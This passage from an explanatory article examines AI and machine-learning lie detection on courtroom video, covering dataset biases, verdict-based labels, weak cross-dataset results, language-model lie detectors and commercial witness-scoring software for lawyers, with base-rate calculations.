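A more serious problem was that the clips showed only 58 people, by the team's count, and often all of a person's clips had the same label. (*SVC 2025* gives 56 speakers, and Şen and colleagues give 59.) Suppose a defendant appears in five deceptive clips, four of them in the training set. A system can label the fifth correctly by recognising the defendant's face or voice, or the wood panelling behind the witness stand, without having learned anything about lying.

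Wu, Singh and colleagues prevented this by splitting the data by person. They divided the speakers into ten groups, trained the system on nine and tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested it on every group. Each test used about six people who were not in the training data for that round.

Şen and colleagues identify two papers, with reported accuracies of 84% and 97%, that appear to have left clips of the same person in both the training and test sets. In a third paper, researchers reported 96% but conceded that their system might have learned patterns peculiar to a small dataset. Keeping each person's clips in only one set removes one source of misleading scores, but it doesn't show that a system will work on other kinds of recordings. Belavadi, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *MultiModal Deception Detection*, found no good evidence that such systems do.

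### What DARE's results mean

The table gives DARE's scores with the type of classifier that did best overall, along with two comparisons.

| Input | AUC (precision-recall) |
|---|---:|
| Transcript | 0.65 |
| Expression detectors | 0.75 |
| Sound | 0.77 |
| Motion | 0.77 |
| Motion and expression detectors | 0.83 |
| All four (the fully automatic system) | 0.877 |
| Hand-labelled expressions, motion and sound | 0.922 |
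| Ten human viewers per clip | 0.81 |

The paper defines AUC as the area under the precision-recall curve, so ranking these clips at random would give about 0.52, the share of clips that are deceptive. DARE scored far higher on people who were not in its training data, and any criticism of the system has to account for that result.

An AUC is easy to mistake for an accuracy rate. Vice described DARE as "almost 90 percent accurate", but an AUC of 0.877 does not mean that the system labelled 88% of the clips correctly. The paper does not set a threshold for labelling a clip deceptive or report how many errors the system would make at one. Vice also said that the videos showed actors in mock trials, but the trials were real.

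There are reasons to think that 0.877 is somewhat too high. The team tried seven types of classifier, and with the same inputs the other six scored between 0.78 and 0.85. Because the team chose the best one after seeing the scores, its lead partly reflects luck. Adding another input to the automatic system also never lowered the score of any of the seven, which is odd because a useless input should sometimes do harm with only 104 clips. Tuning the weights on the same clips used for the final scores could explain this pattern. The paper reports only that the weights came from cross-validation, which means repeatedly splitting the data into training and test portions.

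The expression detectors detected expressions poorly, with an average AUC of 0.65 and a range from 0.75 for protruding lips down to 0.48 for upturned lip corners. Yet with the most suitable classifier, their output separated deceptive from truthful clips with an AUC of 0.81, close to the 0.83 achieved with hand-labelled expressions alone. Errors on four-second pieces may partly cancel out over a whole clip. A detector that mistakes other movements for frowns may also give the classifier useful information about those movements. If this second explanation is right, DARE's success is weak evidence that frowning is related to lying.

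People also did well on these clips. Wu, Singh and colleagues showed each clip to ten online workers and scored it by the share who thought the speaker was deceptive. The workers' combined result of 0.81 is so far above the near-chance results of most lie-detection research that the paper calls the dataset "relatively easier" than earlier ones. Pooling ten opinions helps because individual mistakes partly cancel out. Some workers may also have recognised a famous defendant and remembered the verdict.

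DARE's advantage was greatest when the workers watched without sound, where they did much worse than its visual component. With sound alone, they did as well as with the full video. So the software picked up visual cues that viewers missed, as developers of behavioural analysis have long said it could.

The program may have picked up signs of lying, but the two groups of clips also differ in other ways. Many of the deceptive speakers are defendants under questioning who face a serious charge. The truthful ones include witnesses with less at stake and exonerees who made statements for the Innocence Project. A program could separate many of these clips by detecting who looks like a person on trial. It could even use recording quality, if the two groups tended to come from different cameras and microphones.

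### One label for each speaker

A guilty verdict does not establish that the defendant was lying in any particular half-minute, so Şen and colleagues gave each speaker a single label, "deceptive" after a guilty verdict and "truthful" after an acquittal or exoneration. There were 24 deceptive and 35 truthful speakers. The team averaged the measurements from each person's clips, trained a classifier on 58 people, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this so that each person was tested once.

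They built two versions of the detector. The semi-automatic one used facial expressions and head movements that people had labelled by hand. The automatic one used OpenFace to track the facial muscles and Google's speech recognition to transcribe the words. The table shows the best result for each input.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---:|
| Always answering "truthful" | 59% |
| Automatic, face only | 62% |
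| Automatic, voice only | 63% |
| Automatic, words only | 72% |
| Automatic, all three | 73% |
| Hand-labelled face only | 81% |
| Hand-labelled face, with voice | 83% |

The automatic system correctly classified 43 of the 59 speakers (73%). A program that called everyone truthful would have correctly classified 35 (59%). With so few speakers, the 95% confidence interval for the system's accuracy runs from about 60% to 83%, so its true advantage could be large or almost nothing.

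Automatic face reading did barely better than calling everyone truthful. Nearly all of the automatic system's success came from words, and that success is hard to interpret. The speech recogniser made about 60 errors for every 100 words spoken, and its transcripts included the interviewer's speech. The classifier may have learned partly from the questions, since lawyers and police question a murder suspect differently from an eyewitness.

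There is similar evidence in the hand-made transcripts, which contained only the speaker's own words and in which "not" was the strongest sign of deception. Şen and colleagues observe that deceptive speakers concentrated on denying accusations while truthful ones explained past events. That also fairly describes how defendants differ from witnesses, since even an innocent defendant has to deny the accusation.

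The gap between 73% and 83% shows how much the human annotators contributed. Şen and colleagues expect sharper video to narrow it, and they may be right, since OpenFace could not find the speaker's face in four of the clips. But the annotators' overall impression of a speaker could have influenced whether they labelled a face as scowling. In that case, human judgement of demeanour was one of the semi-automatic system's inputs. Şen and colleagues also report a result of 84%, but they explain that it came from choosing the weights on the test data and treat 83% as the proper figure.

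The team compared its systems with three people, who scored 62%, 77% and 77% when they watched the full videos. Their average of 72% is just below the automatic system's score, and the paper concludes that the machine did better, although two of the three people beat it. Each human score is also a whole number of thirteenths (76.92%, for instance, is ten out of thirteen), and none corresponds to a whole number of people out of 59. The comparison therefore seems to rest on a much smaller group than the paper describes, possibly only 13 speakers, in which case a one-point difference would be meaningless.

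### What a machine learns from verdicts

All these results depend on the labels. The Faculty Lounge post, written within weeks of the first paper, objected that the Michigan program had learned to predict which people a jury or judge had disbelieved, rather than to identify liars. The behaviours it associated with lying could be real signs or jurors' stereotypes, and there was no way to tell which from the data.

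Suppose 200 defendants deny the charges, and 100 of them are guilty. Scowling is unrelated to guilt, so 40 of the guilty and 40 of the innocent scowl. Juries mostly follow the evidence but are somewhat more likely to convict a defendant who scowls.

| Defendants | Convicted | Acquitted |
|---|---:|---:|
| Guilty, scowling (40) | 36 | 4 |
| Guilty, not scowling (60) | 42 | 18 |
| Innocent, scowling (40) | 12 | 28 |
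| Innocent, not scowling (60) | 6 | 54 |

Half of the 96 convicted defendants scowled, compared with 31% of the 104 who were acquitted. A researcher who trusted the verdicts would report that liars scowl more. A program that labelled every scowling defendant a liar would match the verdict in 120 of the 200 cases (60%), but it would be right about who lied in only 100 (50%), which is no better than chance.

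In the same table, a perfect lie detector would agree with only 160 of the 200 verdicts, a score of 80%, because the juries got the other 40 wrong. A program that had learned to imitate jurors, including their prejudices, could score higher. If one label in ten in a dataset is wrong, a system that matches 97% of the labels must be reproducing most of the mistakes. Nobody knows how many labels in the Real-life Trial dataset are wrong, so nobody knows at what point a higher score stops indicating better lie detection.

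The dataset includes people whom courts had wrongly convicted. The labelling rules count their denials as truthful after exoneration, but would have counted the same denials as deceptive at their original trials. *Verbal and Nonverbal Clues for Real-life Deception Detection* (Pérez-Rosas, Abouelenien and colleagues, 2015), a companion study with its own set of 118 clips, quotes one exoneree. The judge had misread his demeanour and, he recalled, given him a longer sentence for failing to show remorse. He explained, "I can't show remorse for something I didn't do".

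A recording of Melissa Lucio denying that she killed her daughter would have been labelled "deceptive" since her conviction in 2008. If the Court of Criminal Appeals had accepted her trial judge's finding of innocence and cleared her, the same video would have been relabelled "truthful".

Some of this criticism is too sweeping. A law professor commenting on the Faculty Lounge post pointed out that not all the labels came from verdicts, although she added that police investigations can be just as unreliable. Most people convicted at trial are probably guilty, and a guilty defendant who denies the crime is lying. Exonerations often follow strong new evidence, so many of the labels are surely correct. But the mistakes may not be random. If jurors rely on demeanour at all, their mistakes will tend to involve people who look dishonest, and those mistakes mislead a face-reading system more than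 random ones would.

Şen and colleagues accept that it is hard to know the truth about every clip. They argue that one label per person fits the evidence better, because a trial reaches a verdict on a person, and that jurors face the same task. This removes one source of error, since a guilty defendant's true statements no longer count as individual lies. But they state that their evaluation assumes the trial outcome is correct, so a wrongful conviction still produces a wrong label.

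Their solution also changes what the system predicts, because a label based on the verdict records whether a court found someone guilty. Ordinary witnesses are not on trial, and it is unclear from the published rule how to label them, though they are the people a court would most often want to assess. For defendants, a program that predicts verdicts gives jurors little they can use, because its output reflects the decisions of earlier juries, whose reasons they cannot examine.

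Researchers can rarely get both high stakes and certain labels. The companion study also collected television interviews in which people gave their opinions of films that did not exist. Those people were certainly making things up, but they risked only embarrassment. Confessions don't provide certain labels for serious crimes because, according to MIT Technology Review, guilty people who beat a polygraph almost never admit it afterwards, while innocent people who fail one often confess falsely.

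Researchers still use the Real-life Trial dataset, the high-stakes option in that choice. *SVC 2026* (2026), the report on this year's research competition, lists the dataset's 121 clips as one of four training collections and describes their labels as based on judicial outcomes.

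## What happened when the courtroom results were retested

By 2022 researchers had reported scores of up to 100% on the Real-life Trial clips. *Can lies be faked?* (Camara, Maul and colleagues, 2022) lists eight papers with results above 90%, with the note "vague methodology" beside the perfect score. Other researchers have since looked for explanations for the high scores that are unrelated to lying, and tried similar systems on recordings from other sources.

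### Guessing from the speaker's sex

One simple explanation came from the University of Cambridge. Mambreyan, in *Investigating Computer Vision-Based Approaches in Lie Detection*, counted the trial clips by sex. Women speak in 76 of them, and 64.5% of those have the label "lie". Men speak in 45, and only 26.7% of those do. In whole clips, that gives:

| Speaker | Labelled "lie" | Labelled "truth" | Total |
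|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Women | 49 | 27 | 76 |
| Men | 12 | 33 | 45 |
| Total | 61 | 60 | 121 |

A program that called every woman a liar and every man truthful would be right about 49 of the women's clips and 33 of the men's, which is 82 out of 121, or 68%. Its sensitivity would be 80% and its specificity 55%. Its accuracy would be higher than the 54% that people average in lie-detection experiments, even though it used only the witness's sex.

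The counts don't show that women lie more in court. According to *SVC 2025*, the clips feature 21 women and 35 men, so the average woman appears 3.6 times and the average man 1.3 times. One person appears in 21 of the 110 clips that Camara and colleagues considered usable. A few women filmed throughout long trials could account for much of the imbalance.

In *Dataset Bias in Deception Detection*, Mambreyan and Punskaya (2022) tested whether software could exploit the link between speakers' sex and the "lie" and "truth" labels in the courtroom data. They trained a classifier to recognise the speaker's sex, using the same kind of motion measurements as DARE, the Maryland system, and then counted each "female" as "lie" and each "male" as "truth". This matched 64.6% of the labels, although the classifier had never been trained on them. A classifier trained on the labels, using the same measurements,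 matched 57.4%.

The normally trained classifier had a higher AUC, 69.3% against 59.3% (the abstract does not specify which curve), so it ranked the clips better even though it misclassified more of them. The seven-point gap in accuracy was only about nine clips. Overall, a system with no information about lying seems to have done roughly as well as one trained to detect it.

Mambreyan also reports a version of the test that used hand-marked facial expressions and seven types of classifier. Classifiers trained on the honesty labels scored 72 to 78%, and those trained on sex scored 60 to 65%. Even perfect knowledge of the speaker's sex gives only 68% accuracy on these clips, so sex alone can't explain a score of 78%, let alone 97%. Other shortcuts, such as recognising individual speakers, could explain the rest.

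The Maryland team put all of each person's clips in either the training or the test set, but a program can still learn the sex shortcut from some women and apply it to others. Discarding poor footage doesn't remove the shortcut either. The same crude rule is right for 77 (70%) of the 110 clips that Camara and colleagues kept.

Mambreyan and Punskaya also tested leading techniques on a collection without this bias, and the techniques did no better than chance. Mambreyan concludes that there is "no evidence that AI Lie Detection actually works", which goes a little too far. The people in the unbiased recordings probably had little to lose, since Camara and colleagues knew of no other public video collection of high-stakes lies. A defender of the technology can reply that such people have less fear to reveal, but would still need evidence from somewhere other than the trial clips.

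### Testing on recordings from elsewhere

A program that relies on a shortcut, such as the speaker's sex, should fail on recordings where the shortcut does not hold. In Camara and colleagues' version of Box of Lies, a collection of clips from a guessing game on an American talk show, men lied in 60% of their clips and women in 47%, the reverse of the trial pattern. A program that learned from this collection to label men as lying and women as truthful would be right about only 33 of the 110 usable trial clips (30%). A real sign of lying should carry over better, though it may be weaker when the stakes differ.

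Researchers mostly run such cross-dataset tests on a handful of public collections, which *SVC 2026* describes.

| Collection | Size | What the speakers do |
|---|---|---|
| Bag-of-Lies | 325 clips, 35 people | Describe pictures in a laboratory, choosing when to lie |
| MU3D | 320 clips, 80 people | Describe people they like or dislike, with two truths and two lies each |
| Box of Lies | 1,049 utterances, host and 26 guests | Describe a hidden object to an opponent |
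| DOLOS | 1,675 clips, 213 people | Tell true or false stories on a British comedy show |

Guo, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Cross-Domain Audio-Visual Deception Detection*, made the first large comparison of this kind, using 108 of the trial clips. One of their models analysed a picture of the sound frequencies in each recording. It was right 76% of the time when they trained and tested it on separate parts of the trial collection. When they trained it on the trial clips and tested it on other collections, its accuracy was 47% on Bag-of-Lies, 52% on MU3D and 53% on a cleaned-up set from Box of Lies. The models that used the face, gaze or expressions did little better after the same training, reaching at most 54% on Bag-of-Lies and 57% on MU3D. The team's best method for combining several training collections and several signals averaged just under 60%.

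One of their results is more encouraging. A model that worked on the raw sound of the voice, trained on Bag-of-Lies and MU3D, scored between 64% and 69% on the trial clips under three different training schedules. Something it learned from laboratory volunteers apparently helped with defendants and witnesses. But a voice also reveals the speaker's sex, Bag-of-Lies has its own sex bias, and a rule based on sex scores 68% on the full set of trial clips. A score in that range therefore can't be counted as lie detection until the system's results for men and women have been checked separately.

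More recent systems use multimodal language models, which take in video and sound and produce text. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *DecepGPT*, adapted one that other researchers had built for analysing emotion. It reached 88% on the trial clips after training on that collection, and averaged 60% in cross-dataset tests on DOLOS, Bag-of-Lies and MU3D. Those tests didn't use the trial clips, so the two figures come from versions of the system trained on different data. Still, a method that did very well on the trial clips had only modest results on unfamiliar recordings. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *DeceptionX*, ran the same three tests with a similar model and averaged 57%.

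A third team trained a model on DOLOS and MDPE, a collection that also records the speakers' personality and emotions. *ThinkDeception* (Song, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model scored 71% on the trial clips. The table shows these results alongside the winning entries in two research competitions.

| System | Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---:|
| DecepGPT (Huang and colleagues) | MU3D, Bag-of-Lies | DOLOS | 63% |
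| DecepGPT | DOLOS, MU3D | Bag-of-Lies | 60% |
| DecepGPT | DOLOS, Bag-of-Lies | MU3D | 57% |
| DeceptionX (Zhang and colleagues) | MU3D, Bag-of-Lies | DOLOS | 58% |
| DeceptionX | DOLOS, MU3D | Bag-of-Lies | 56% |
| DeceptionX | DOLOS, Bag-of-Lies | MU3D | 56% |
| Winner, *SVC 2025* | Trial clips, Bag-of-Lies, MU3D | Final test set, not named | 62% |
| Winner, *SVC 2026* | Trial clips, Bag-of-Lies, MU3D, Box of Lies | Final test set, not named | 71% |
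| ThinkDeception (Song and colleagues) | DOLOS, MDPE | Trial clips | 71% |
| ThinkDeception | DOLOS, MDPE | Box of Lies | 69% |

The apparent progress in the 2026 competition came from the winner, and the rest of the field did much worse. The winning team turned measurements of facial muscles and emotion into written descriptions and had a language model interpret them. The teams in second and third place had accuracies of 58% and 57%, and F1 scores of 7.7 and 11.3 out of 100. F1 combines sensitivity with precision, and falls close to zero when a system almost never identifies the class it is looking for. The two systems probably gave nearly every clip the same answer, which was right more than half the time. In 2025 the top three entries had been much closer together, with accuracies between 59% and 62%.

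ThinkDeception's 71% on the trial clips is the best evidence here that a system can learn about lying from other material and apply it to court footage. Three older methods trained on the same data scored only 59 or 60%. Song and colleagues state that they reserved the trial clips and Box of Lies for testing. However, they also describe writing step-by-step explanations for clips from all four collections and using some of them in the first stage of training, so it is unclear whether the test clips were kept entirely out of training. After that first stage, the model scored only 56% on the trial clips, which suggests that it hadn't simply learned their labels.

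The trial collection is also too small to support many firm conclusions. With 121 clips, the 95% confidence interval around the 71% accuracy runs from about 62% to 78%, and it should be wider because many clips show the same people. The interval includes the 68% accuracy possible when predicting from a person's sex alone. In the full Box of Lies collection, 82% of the utterances are lies, so answering "lie" every time would beat the 69% accuracy achieved on it, unless the team balanced the test set.

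Huang and colleagues face a similar problem with their own collection of 1,695 clips from the United States, German, Vietnamese and Bulgarian versions of the television game *To Tell the Truth*. Three contestants claim the same identity and two of them are lying, so two-thirds of the clips show lies. DecepGPT averaged 63% accuracy when it was trained and tested on clips from the same country, and 58% when it was trained and tested on different countries. A program that always answered "lie" would have scored 67%, unless the test sets were more balanced than the collection.

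MU3D is the hardest collection to score well on by using shortcuts. Every speaker tells two truths and two lies, so knowing who someone is, or whether they are a man or a woman, doesn't help a program. DecepGPT and DeceptionX both scored only 61% on MU3D, even when they trained on other clips from it. Such low scores would be expected if shortcuts explain much of the success on the trial clips. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2025) suggests another explanation that fits the scores, which is that people following laboratory instructions can hide signs that a witness in real trouble cannot. Separating the two explanations would take high-stakes recordings with a design like MU3D's.

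### Asking a language model who is lying

Miah and colleagues tested general-purpose models instead of building a special lie detector. Two that accept video, LLaVA-NeXT-Video and Qwen2-VL, scored 52% and 51% on the trial clips from the picture alone. With the transcript added, both scored about 64%. On MU3D, neither scored above 53%, with or without the transcript.

One possible reason is that the models missed movements in the videos. LLaVA-NeXT-Video described a woman in one clip as composed, with "minimal hand gestures", although human annotators had recorded complex movements of both hands. Qwen2-VL's developers had trained it on two frames per second, so it could easily miss anything that lasted less than half a second. More computing power can fix this, and the failure is little evidence of whether the missed movements would have revealed a lie.

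More recent models have not done clearly better without special training. Zhang and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, both video and sound. It scored 62% on DOLOS, 53% on Bag-of-Lies and 52% on MU3D. In tests by Song and colleagues, the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 39.5% on the trial clips, and two models from the Qwen family scored 38% and 40%. Scores so far below 50% are unlikely to be due to chance. The models may all have treated signs of truthfulness in this footage as signs of lying. Miah and colleagues report that language models often treat "um" as a sign of deception, but Şen and colleagues had found it more typical of the truthful speakers in these clips.

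A cue can also be useful in one collection and misleading in another. When the language model LLaMA 3.1 called a statement deceptive because it was vague, it was right 11 times out of 14 on the trial statements but 5 times out of 16 on MU3D, where people talk about their friends and are often vague without hiding anything.

The best result for a model without special training in the study by Miah and colleagues came from GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024. It scored 80% on the trial clips when given their transcripts and some labelled examples. Its best score on MU3D was 56%. GPT-4o may have found verbal signs of lying that matter only when the stakes are high, but other explanations are less favourable to the model.

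One possible explanation is that the model recognised the trials. Jodi Arias's trial, for example, was heavily covered in the news, and a language model trained on that coverage would have learned the verdict, from which it could probably infer the label. The labels themselves may also have been in the training data, because one of the dataset's creators has put the collection online, with transcripts.

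The choice of examples may also have raised the score. Miah and colleagues got 72% when they chose the labelled examples at random and 80% when they chose transcripts similar to the one under test. In a collection with so few speakers, the most similar transcript may well be another answer by the same witness. Unless the team excluded that witness's other answers from the examples, GPT-4o could have copied the label from one of them.

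Some evidence counts against recognition as the main explanation. With no labelled examples, GPT-4o scored only 65 to 66% on trial transcripts, even with added descriptions of the speaker's gestures, voice or appearance. It should have scored higher if it had memorised most of the verdicts. It may have recognised only a few famous defendants, or it may not have used what it had memorised to answer the question.

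Researchers could test this fairly easily. They could ask the model to name the case behind each transcript, then compare its accuracy on the cases it identifies with its accuracy on the rest. They could also replace names, places and memorable details with invented ones and see whether the score falls. The best test would use testimony from trials held after the model's training ended, which cannot be in its training data. If accuracy stayed at 80% on new and obscure trials, that would show the model didn't need to recognise the cases, although the verdict-based labels would still be a problem.

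Many of these systems also write out their reasons, which developers present as an advantage for investigators. DecepGPT, for example, lists visual and audio cues before giving its verdict. Huang and colleagues show a failure in which the model relied on behaviour that wasn't in the video. A person can catch this mistake by checking the recording, but it is harder to check whether behaviour that did occur justified the conclusion.

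The training method for ThinkDeception makes this worse. Song and colleagues rewarded the model for pointing out a conflict between words, face and voice when the clip was labelled "lie", and penalised it for doing so when the label was "truth". The training therefore favoured describing a conflict whenever the model was going to answer "deceptive". A lawyer might read "the smile contradicts the voice" as independent support for the model's verdict, when it could be only a restatement of it.

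### LegalEye and the case for better data

*LegalEye* (2025), by a team from the University of Texas at Dallas and Konkuk University in South Korea, is the most direct attempt to fix the trial collection. The researchers merged the original clips so that each of the 56 speakers counted once, then added 199 new English-language videos from YouTube. They also collected videos of 109 Spanish speakers and 112 speakers of Tagalog, a language of the Philippines. They balanced the collections by sex and, in English, matched the proportions of Black, white and Hispanic speakers between the truthful and deceptive groups. These changes are serious improvements and address the particular shortcut found at Cambridge.

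The headline accuracies of 97% for English, 85% for Spanish and 86% for Tagalog all come from dividing the team's own videos into training and test portions. The system analyses words, voice and face, but its accuracy in English comes almost entirely from the face. Facial measurements alone reached a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 98.6%, compared with about 63% for words alone.

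A result of almost 99% is surprising for a method this simple. The face model receives 39 numbers per video, mostly the strength of various muscle movements and emotions, averaged over the whole clip, so it has no information about when anything happened. Şen and colleagues got only 62% by averaging the output of one of the same face-tracking programs. The larger collection should help, but an increase this large needs further explanation.

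The labels make the face model's score harder to believe. The researchers assumed that each verdict was correct and labelled the clips accordingly, even when the speaker was talking about something unrelated to the case. They cite an estimate that courts later overturn about 6% of convictions that lead to imprisonment. If 6% of the "deceptive" labels were wrong for that reason and every "truthful" label were right, a perfect lie detector would have a balanced accuracy of 97% against these labels. The face model scored higher, perhaps because the verdicts in its videos were unusually reliable, or because it found some other difference between people who lost their cases and people who won.

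The footage suggests some possible explanations. Broadcasters had released some of the videos after the verdict, and a convicted person may look miserable whether or not a particular statement is true. The people who cropped the videos also knew how each one was labelled. Choosing where a clip starts and stops takes judgement, although the team argues that cropping involved none and could not affect the result. The published discussion of Tagalog is also inconsistent, because it mentions combined accuracies of up to about 99% and later says that the combined model underperformed.

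*LegalEye* rules out using its system for real-time decisions in court, partly because jurors hear testimony live and would have no time to use the analysis. It also warns against generalising beyond its videos and calls for tests on independent trial recordings. It recommends the system for depositions and interviews before trial, where it might help lawyers predict how a witness will come across in court. Labels taken from verdicts suit that purpose better than they suit lie detection, although a lawyer would have to remember that a "deceptive" score might only mean that a loss is likely.

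There are reasons to expect accuracy to improve. On the three cross-dataset tests that DecepGPT and DeceptionX both used, the newer systems averaged 57% and 60%, up from 53% and 54% for two systems from 2022 and 2023. Training collections have grown from 121 clips to well over a thousand. The newest general-purpose models in these experiments date from 2025, and later ones may detect more. The 60% average is also higher than the 54% that people average, though the two figures come from different recordings.

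An accuracy of 60% is still far too low to be useful against an individual. Suppose a system with 60% sensitivity and 60% specificity assesses 1,000 statements, of which 100 are lies. It flags 60 lies and 360 true statements, so 14% of the statements it flags are lies. If sensitivity and specificity were both 71%, that figure would rise to 21%.

A convincing test would use recordings from courts or police forces that supplied none of the training data. Statements would be labelled true or false using evidence that doesn't depend on how anyone behaved, such as a location record that contradicts an alibi. Ideally each speaker would tell both verified truths and verified lies about serious matters, as suspects sometimes do in a single interview, so that a program could not score higher by recognising defendants, women or famous faces. The developers would fix the system and its threshold before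 seeing the recordings. With one statement from each of about 320 speakers, a score of 70% would have a margin of error of five percentage points either way, small enough to distinguish it from the 60% that DecepGPT averages now.

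## Commercial software that scores witnesses for lawyers

Lawyers don't have to wait for such a test to buy software that scores witnesses. Several companies sell it, mostly for analysing depositions or preparing witnesses to testify. The companies make quite different claims about their products, and the cautious claims are harder to check than the bold ones.

### Three products and a document checker

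TruthOrLie is an app marketed to lawyers that rates how likely a witness is to be lying. A lawyer gives it a video or live feed of a deposition, and it shows the rating as up to four red bars. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Can Tell if You're Lying, App Marketed to Lawyers Contends* (2025), the founder, Michael Breyer, built it by giving an algorithm videos of people known to have lied and having it look for similarities in their speech, faces and body language. Breyer, who also founded a courtroom transcription service, said the app's accuracy in internal tests was "constantly over 70%".

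The company's demonstration video includes Bill Clinton and the baseball player Alex Rodriguez, who denied on television in 2007 ever taking performance-enhancing drugs and admitted years later that he had. The app gives Rodriguez's denial four bars and the word "lie". These clips show that the app can flag some famous lies, but to judge it, a lawyer would also need to see its ratings for people who truthfully denied an accusation in an equally hostile interview. Training raises the same issue, because behaviour common to liars is useful only if truthful people under similar questioning don't share it.

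Lexitas, an American company that supplies court reporters and other litigation services, makes a more cautious claim for Deposition Insights+. The platform mainly searches and summarises transcripts, and analysis of behaviour on video is an optional extra. According to Lexitas' *Can AI Really Read a Witness?* (2025), the software can extract up to 30,000 features, from eye movements and breathing patterns to average sentence length. It gives each answer a positive score and a negative score, both from 0 to 100, by comparing the witness with their own behaviour during that day's deposition. Jason Primuth, the company's chief innovation officer, says that people can "sincerely believe something inaccurate", and that the system does not try to declare anyone truthful or deceitful.

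On the day it published that article, Lexitas (2025) announced that customers could use the video analysis to "evaluate witness demeanor and credibility". A lawyer who has paid for an assessment of credibility will probably read a high negative score as a sign of dishonesty.

The cautious version is also difficult to prove wrong. If TruthOrLie labels an answer a lie and documents later confirm the answer, the app made a mistake, but no later discovery can contradict a negative score of 80 that means only that the witness's behaviour changed. A fair test would check whether answers with high negative scores turn out to be false more often than the same witness's other answers.

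The software measures 30,000 features of each answer. If it counted as unusual any measurement in the most extreme 1% for that witness, the average answer would have 300 unusual measurements, even if the witness was honest throughout. The usefulness of the score therefore depends on how the software combines the measurements, which the Lexitas article does not explain.

Bond Solon, a British company that prepares people for cross-examination, sells its software to the witness's own side. Bond Solon's *The Use of Emotion AI in Witness Familiarisation* describes the software, called REACT. The witness gives a short video interview on a neutral topic while the software tracks facial signals and attention. It then produces a report for the lawyers and trainers, with a timeline of emotional intensity and a list of the dominant emotions. The company's brochure, *Witness Familiarisation*, gives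 the price as £200 per witness.

REACT is meant to help truthful witnesses whose hesitation might look like evasion. Observers do often disbelieve honest people who have an unfortunate manner. But the brochure also says it can help lawyers "identify the most credible, consistent and relevant witnesses". An interview about a neutral topic shows at most how someone comes across, not whether their evidence is consistent or relevant. The technology is also new to this work. A co-founder of A-dapt, which supplies it, wrote on Product Hunt that A-dapt had tested it in soft-skills training and was still exploring which uses, including witness preparation, would benefit most.

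During a deposition, software from Wexler, a London company, flags answers that seem to contradict the case documents lawyers have uploaded. It does not assess the witness's manner. *From Document Review to Fact Intelligence* (3 Geeks and Law Blog, 2026) explains that the program first converts messy material, such as messages and footnotes, into structured facts and then analyses them. Wexler's founder, Gregory Mostyn, told Bloomberg Government that it wasn't up to the company to determine whether something was a lie.

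| Product | What it analyses | What the lawyer gets | What the company claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthOrLie | Face, voice, speech patterns | A lie rating of up to four bars | Over 70% accuracy in its own tests |
| Deposition Insights+ | Video, sound and language | Two scores from 0 to 100 for each answer | Finds changes from the witness's own behaviour |
| REACT | Face and attention in a neutral interview | A report on emotions and engagement | Finds weaknesses to work on before a hearing |
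| Wexler | Statements and case documents | A possible contradiction and its source | Finds conflicts that a lawyer can verify |

Wexler can also be wrong, because the software may misunderstand an answer, the document may contain a mistake, or an honest witness may have forgotten a meeting. But the lawyer can open the email and decide what it shows, whereas four red bars come with no source to check. Document checking also misses any lie that the documents don't contradict, and those may be the lies a lawyer most wants to catch.

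Other developers are working on the same idea. LawSites' *Verbit Launches Legal Visor, an AI-Powered Tool to Deliver Real-Time Deposition Insights* (2025) describes a tool that compares testimony with case documents and the witness's earlier statements. Stanford Law School's *Detecting Deceptive Behavior in Court Hearings and Cross-Examinations* describes a project that also aims to detect omissions and *paltering*, which means misleading people with true statements. The project's prototype gives lawyers the evidence on both sides and the program's reasoning. Lexitas also has a contradiction finder, so its customers can get a transcript reference and a body-language score from the same platform.

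### How many flags would be right

TruthOrLie's figure of 70% comes from the company's own tests, and research systems have lost much of their accuracy on unfamiliar recordings. Even if the app achieves 70% sensitivity and 70% specificity in practice, most of its flags could be wrong. If a witness gives 200 answers in a deposition and 20 are lies, the app would flag 14 of the lies and 54 of the 180 true answers. Only 21% of its 68 flags would be right.

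The result is very different if half the answers are lies.

| | 10% of answers are lies | 50% of answers are lies |
|---|---:|---:|
| Lies flagged | 14 | 70 |
| True answers flagged | 54 | 30 |
| Total flags | 68 | 100 |
| Share of flags that are right | 21% | 70% |
| Lies missed | 6 | 30 |

A company that tests its app on equal numbers of lies and truths will get the results in the right-hand column, while a lawyer questioning a mostly honest witness will get results closer to those in the left-hand column.

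A lawyer could use a stricter threshold by heeding only four-bar ratings. If the scores for lies and for true answers follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags only 5% of true answers would catch about 28% of lies. In the deposition with 20 lies, the app would then flag nine true answers and five or six lies, and miss the other 14 or 15 lies. About 38% of its flags would be right.

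A program that is 70% accurate overall can also be much less accurate on honest answers. Von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024), in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, trained a language model on written statements about people's weekend plans, half of them false. The model was right 67% of the time overall, but it recognised 81% of the lies and only 53% of the true statements. At those rates, a program would flag about 101 of the 200 answers in the deposition, and only 16 of those would be lies.

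Suppose a witness gives 20 honest answers. With a specificity of 70%, the chance that the app flags none of them is 0.7²⁰, or less than one in a thousand, if its errors are independent. On average, it flags six. A witness who lies in two of the 20 answers gets 6.8 flags on average. Chance alone often moves an honest witness's total up or down by two, so the number of flags barely distinguishes the two witnesses.

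The errors probably aren't independent, because a person's manner is fairly stable. Suppose the app wrongly flags half the answers of one group of honest witnesses and a tenth of the answers of another group of the same size. About 94% of these witnesses would still get at least one flag in 20 answers. But the first group would average ten flags each and the second only two, so the app would make some honest people look like habitual liars.

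A flag would still be useful under the original assumptions, because it raises the chance that an answer is a lie from 10% to 21%. A lawyer who followed up all 68 flagged answers would reach 14 of the 20 lies, compared with about seven if the 68 answers were chosen at random. That would help a lawyer with limited time, provided that the 70% figure is correct and the lawyer treats each flag as probably wrong.

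### Does the lawyer stay in charge?

Breyer defends TruthOrLie mainly by arguing that a flag only points a lawyer towards a further question. He gives the example of a witness who denies being close to a member of a company's board. If the app flags the answer with four bars, the lawyer may ask whether the two have ever had lunch, or how often they have gone on holiday together. If the witness then admits to several holidays, the lawyer has real evidence and no longer needs the rating.

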